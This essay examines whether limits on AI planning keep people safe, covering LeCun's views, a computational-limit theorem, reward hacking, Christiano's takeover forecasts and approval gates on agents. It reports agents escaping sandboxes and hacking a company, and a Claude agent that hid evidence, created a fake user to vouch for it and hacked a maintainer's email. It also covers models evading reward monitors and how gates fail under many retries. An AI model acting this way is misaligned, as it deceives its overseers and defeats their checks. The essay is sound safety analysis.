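Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known sceptic about existential risk from AI. While he was at Meta, he called the idea that AI threatens humanity "complete B.S." and said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world, according to TechSpot. In 2024, Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath similarly told New Atlas that his group's study had disproved the fear that larger models would unexpectedly acquire hazardous abilities, including reasoning and planning. GPT-4 failed most small block-stacking puzzles, but the best models now rival conventional planners without using tools, which makes such reassurances harder to believe.

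LeCun still holds that language models are a dead end, but in 2026 he has given other reasons for not worrying. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that almost none of today's agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that acting without being able to do so "might be dangerous". In October he said he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of agents escaping their test environments, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him saying that the agents did what they had been asked to do, and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

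These statements are compatible, since a system can be too weak to take over the world and still break things. But LeCun's description of the incidents as "totally preventable" is less reassuring than it sounds, because it depends on people building good sandboxes, and he said in the same interview that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

LeCun's own research is also meant to give AI the ability to plan. His company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to develop world models, systems that predict the next state of the world from its present state and a proposed action. He says that a machine could use such predictions to plan. If he succeeds, AI's inability to plan will no longer be a reason to think it is safe, and he will need his other arguments. He gave some of them in a talk in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) covered in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발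 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no superhuman system will suddenly appear, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

In the same talk, LeCun said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity and merely replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. He made the exception in passing, but those two fields have some of the easiest and most reliable checks.

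### A claimed mathematical limit

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, argue that some tasks are beyond language models for mathematical reasons. A model that reads $N$ tokens, each represented by $d$ numbers, performs roughly $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, whatever the question. One small Llama model performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the user wants an equation solved or renewable energy explained. A model cannot carry out a task that needs more operations than it performs, so any correct answer it gives to such a task is an accident.

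Sikka and Sikka extend this to checking. Their main example is checking a claim to have found the shortest route through a set of cities, known as the travelling salesperson problem. With 20 cities, comparing the claimed route with every alternative means examining about $10^{17}$ routes. They conclude that one agent cannot in general verify another's work on such problems.

A fixed amount of computation cannot solve every problem, but this limit applies less often than the examples suggest. Sikka and Sikka also cite the multiplication of two large matrices, which takes about $n^3$ operations for matrices with $n$ rows and columns. If the prompt lists both matrices, it contains at least $2n^2$ numbers, so the model performs at least $4n^4 \cdot d$ operations, which is more than enough. For the 20 cities, a standard method called dynamic programming finds the shortest route in about 400 million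 steps, far fewer than the Llama model performs on 17 tokens. The model may still fail at both tasks because it performs the wrong operations, but the theorem wouldn't explain those failures.

*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) urges care in drawing practical conclusions from related impossibility theorems. A proof that a system must fail on some inputs does not show how often people will encounter those inputs.

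Sikka and Sikka doubt that the extra tokens reasoning models write help enough, because each token still comes from the same limited operation and the token limit is too low for many complex tasks. They are right about problems whose difficulty grows exponentially, but large enough versions of those problems also defeat people and ordinary computers. A harmful plan also rarely has to be the best possible one. It only has to work, and checking that can be easy. For example, checking that a route through 20 cities is under 1,000 kilometres takes 20 additions.

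The theorem covers "an LLM, or an LLM-based agent", but Sikka and Sikka narrow that scope in their discussion. They say that their work concerns individual models, that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and that developers are working on composite systems to reduce the limits. An agent that can run a route-finding program isn't confined to the operations of its neural network. Sikka and Sikka conclude that people should take extreme care before using language models where accuracy matters, and they don't offer the theorem as a reassurance.

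### How much comfort each limit gives

Saba, LeCun and others have used "models can't plan" to support several different kinds of comfort:

- Language models cannot carry out long plans at all.
- They can do so only where checks are quick and cheap.
- They need people to check their work, so people stay in charge.

One good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that models cannot carry out long plans at all, and GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the AI Security Institute's hardest network in all 12 completed runs. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model or the feedback was responsible, because a company whose network is broken into is harmed either way.

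The argument from outside checks supports the narrower claim about easy checks, because it implies that agents will do best where checking is easy. *Automation and Validation* (2025) repeats a saying that whatever you can validate, you can automate. An AI that is right 90% of the time can be very useful to someone who can pick out the other 10%. The post also warns that easy consistency checks are necessary but not sufficient. Checking that the money leaving one account equals the money arriving in another will catch many mistakes, but it won't catch a transfer to a thief.

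The limit is real, but it doesn't separate harmless tasks from harmful ones. Breaking into a computer gives quick, clear feedback, whereas settling a disputed scientific question often doesn't. The set of tasks that are easy to check also keeps growing. People build new simulators, models help to write critics, and training on checked answers can enable a model to do similar work without a checker. Anyone who considered agents safe because they were good only at easily checked tasks would have to reassess that judgment whenever a new check became available.

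### People as verifiers

Agents often do need human verifiers. Maintainers found faults in patches that had passed every test, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check each result of the agents' experiments. But an agent can need people's judgement without being under their control, just as a restaurant needs diners to judge its dishes but isn't run by them. Someone who checks one part of a task also may not know what the whole task is for. A translator, for example, might correct a letter without realising it is part of a fraud.

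An agent may also learn to get approval without deserving it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, raised this danger at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he opened the first lecture by warning of a high risk that AI will take over within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would make the important decisions, and a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the odds at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible. In an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than 1%. These estimates are one expert's judgements, not experimental results.

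The reason for the warning, as Field (2026) summarises it in *Sock puppets*, is that training on ratings rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping, and systems are learning to game the grading as they grow more complex. Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation by the AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent had posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge and the project's maintainers stood in its way. According to Field, the agent hid evidence of what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the request, and hacked a maintainer's email.

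One incident can't establish a three-year forecast, but this one counts directly against the idea that human approval keeps people in charge, because the agent needed approval and deceived the people who could give it. An agent with many possible approvers needs to persuade only one of them, and Christiano warned in another of the lectures that a capable system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals off against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

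Automatic graders have the same weakness. Developers can add a monitor to training that lowers the reward when it detects cheating. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, explain that this can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may stop working later. Their alternative, GRAFT, directs what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters, which developers delete after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, GRAFT also prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect.

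*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against the view that stronger models always cheat more. It is less clear how far the result applies outside tests, because Christiano points out that models can notice a test and adjust to what they think the evaluator wants. He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

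### Aims that nobody can rehearse

The argument that planning limits still provide some safety is strongest for the largest harms. An agent can't try to overthrow a particular government 250 times and keep the best attempt. There is no test suite for it, and early signs of progress are ambiguous, since officials who seem to cooperate may be gathering evidence. After a failed attempt, the people under attack also know what to look for and begin to resist. An agent that relies on easy retries therefore loses its main advantage. If a plan has 20 steps and the agent has a 90% chance of getting each one right, with no retries, the plan has about a 12% chance of succeeding.

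The usual answer is that such an aim can be divided into parts that give feedback. Obtaining money changes a balance, breaking into a server gives access to an account, and persuading somebody produces a reply. An agent can practise many of these on unimportant targets or on copies on its own computers. If practice makes 15 of the 20 steps nearly certain and the other five stay at 90%, the plan's chance of success rises from 12% to 59%.

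But parts that each succeed in isolation may not fit together, because one action can spoil the conditions another needs. This was the original difficulty in planning. For example, stealing money may alert the people whose trust the next step needs, and practice on unrelated targets would not reveal the conflict. The agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem ran into a milder form of this problem before they had a shared record of the plan.

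How far this limit protects people depends on how well a system can predict the results of actions it cannot try. People have carried out coups without a full rehearsal, relying on judgement and knowledge of earlier coups. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If he is right, an agent would need few real attempts. Nobody has a good measure of how well today's models would plan without feedback, since the tests that show their strength mostly provide it.

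Planning limits therefore still offer some protection, but only by making harm less likely and slower to arrive. Practising on real targets leaves traces that defenders may notice, while practising in a private simulation leaves none. The protection is greatest against aims that need one coordinated success against people who resist. It is slight against fraud or extortion, where each victim is a separate attempt and a failure does the attacker little harm.

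### Acting without a plan

Kambhampati's distinction between acting and planning points to the opposite conclusion. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he writes that he sees nothing in how language models are trained or used to suggest that they can do "any type of principled reasoning". If he is right, connecting a model to a bank account or a production server gives it the power to act without the ability to work out what its actions will do. LeCun gave much the same warning in April about agents that can't predict consequences.

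Other sceptics agree. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people. This is not okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, but expects harm from connecting unpredictable output to powerful tools. He compared giving such agents hacking tools to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. After reports of another incident in October, this time at Anthropic, Marcus (2026) called in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* for companies to withdraw agents until they can fix them, as they would a car with defective brakes.

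Poor planning makes an agent less likely to succeed at a long, deliberate campaign but more likely to delete something carelessly, so it can be reassuring or alarming depending on the harm in question. The difficult cases involve agents that can reach something dangerous but can't foresee the result, as apparently happened at PocketOS. Tools can make such cases more common because they expand what an agent can reach faster than what it can foresee.

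### Checks that hold an agent back

A verifier can also restrain an agent if the software requires the verifier's approval before the agent acts. LLM-Modulo already has such a gate, since it returns a plan only after every hard critic has accepted it. People can therefore use the loop that helps a weak planner produce good plans to forbid harmful ones as well. It is often easier to specify what an agent must not do than what it should do. For example, people can write a rule against deleting live data without defining what the company wants from its software.

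For this to work, every route to the action has to pass through the gate. The gate should hold the credentials, so an agent can't bypass it with a token found in a file, and it should refuse by default when the verdict is unclear. The agent also mustn't be able to alter the checker or persuade it to change its verdict.

Retries make a generate-and-test loop useful, but they weaken a gate meant to block forbidden actions. If the gate wrongly approves 1% of forbidden actions, an agent that tries 100 different versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, compared with 3% for an agent limited to three attempts. The sensible response to repeated refusals is therefore to stop the agent and call a person, whereas a coding loop would normally return the error and ask for another try. Detailed error messages also weaken the gate, because an agent can use them to find out what the gate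 overlooks.

A gate that checks each action separately can also miss harm that builds up over many actions. If the limit is $100 per payment, an agent can send a thousand payments of $50 and lose $50,000. A gate on payments also has to keep a running total.
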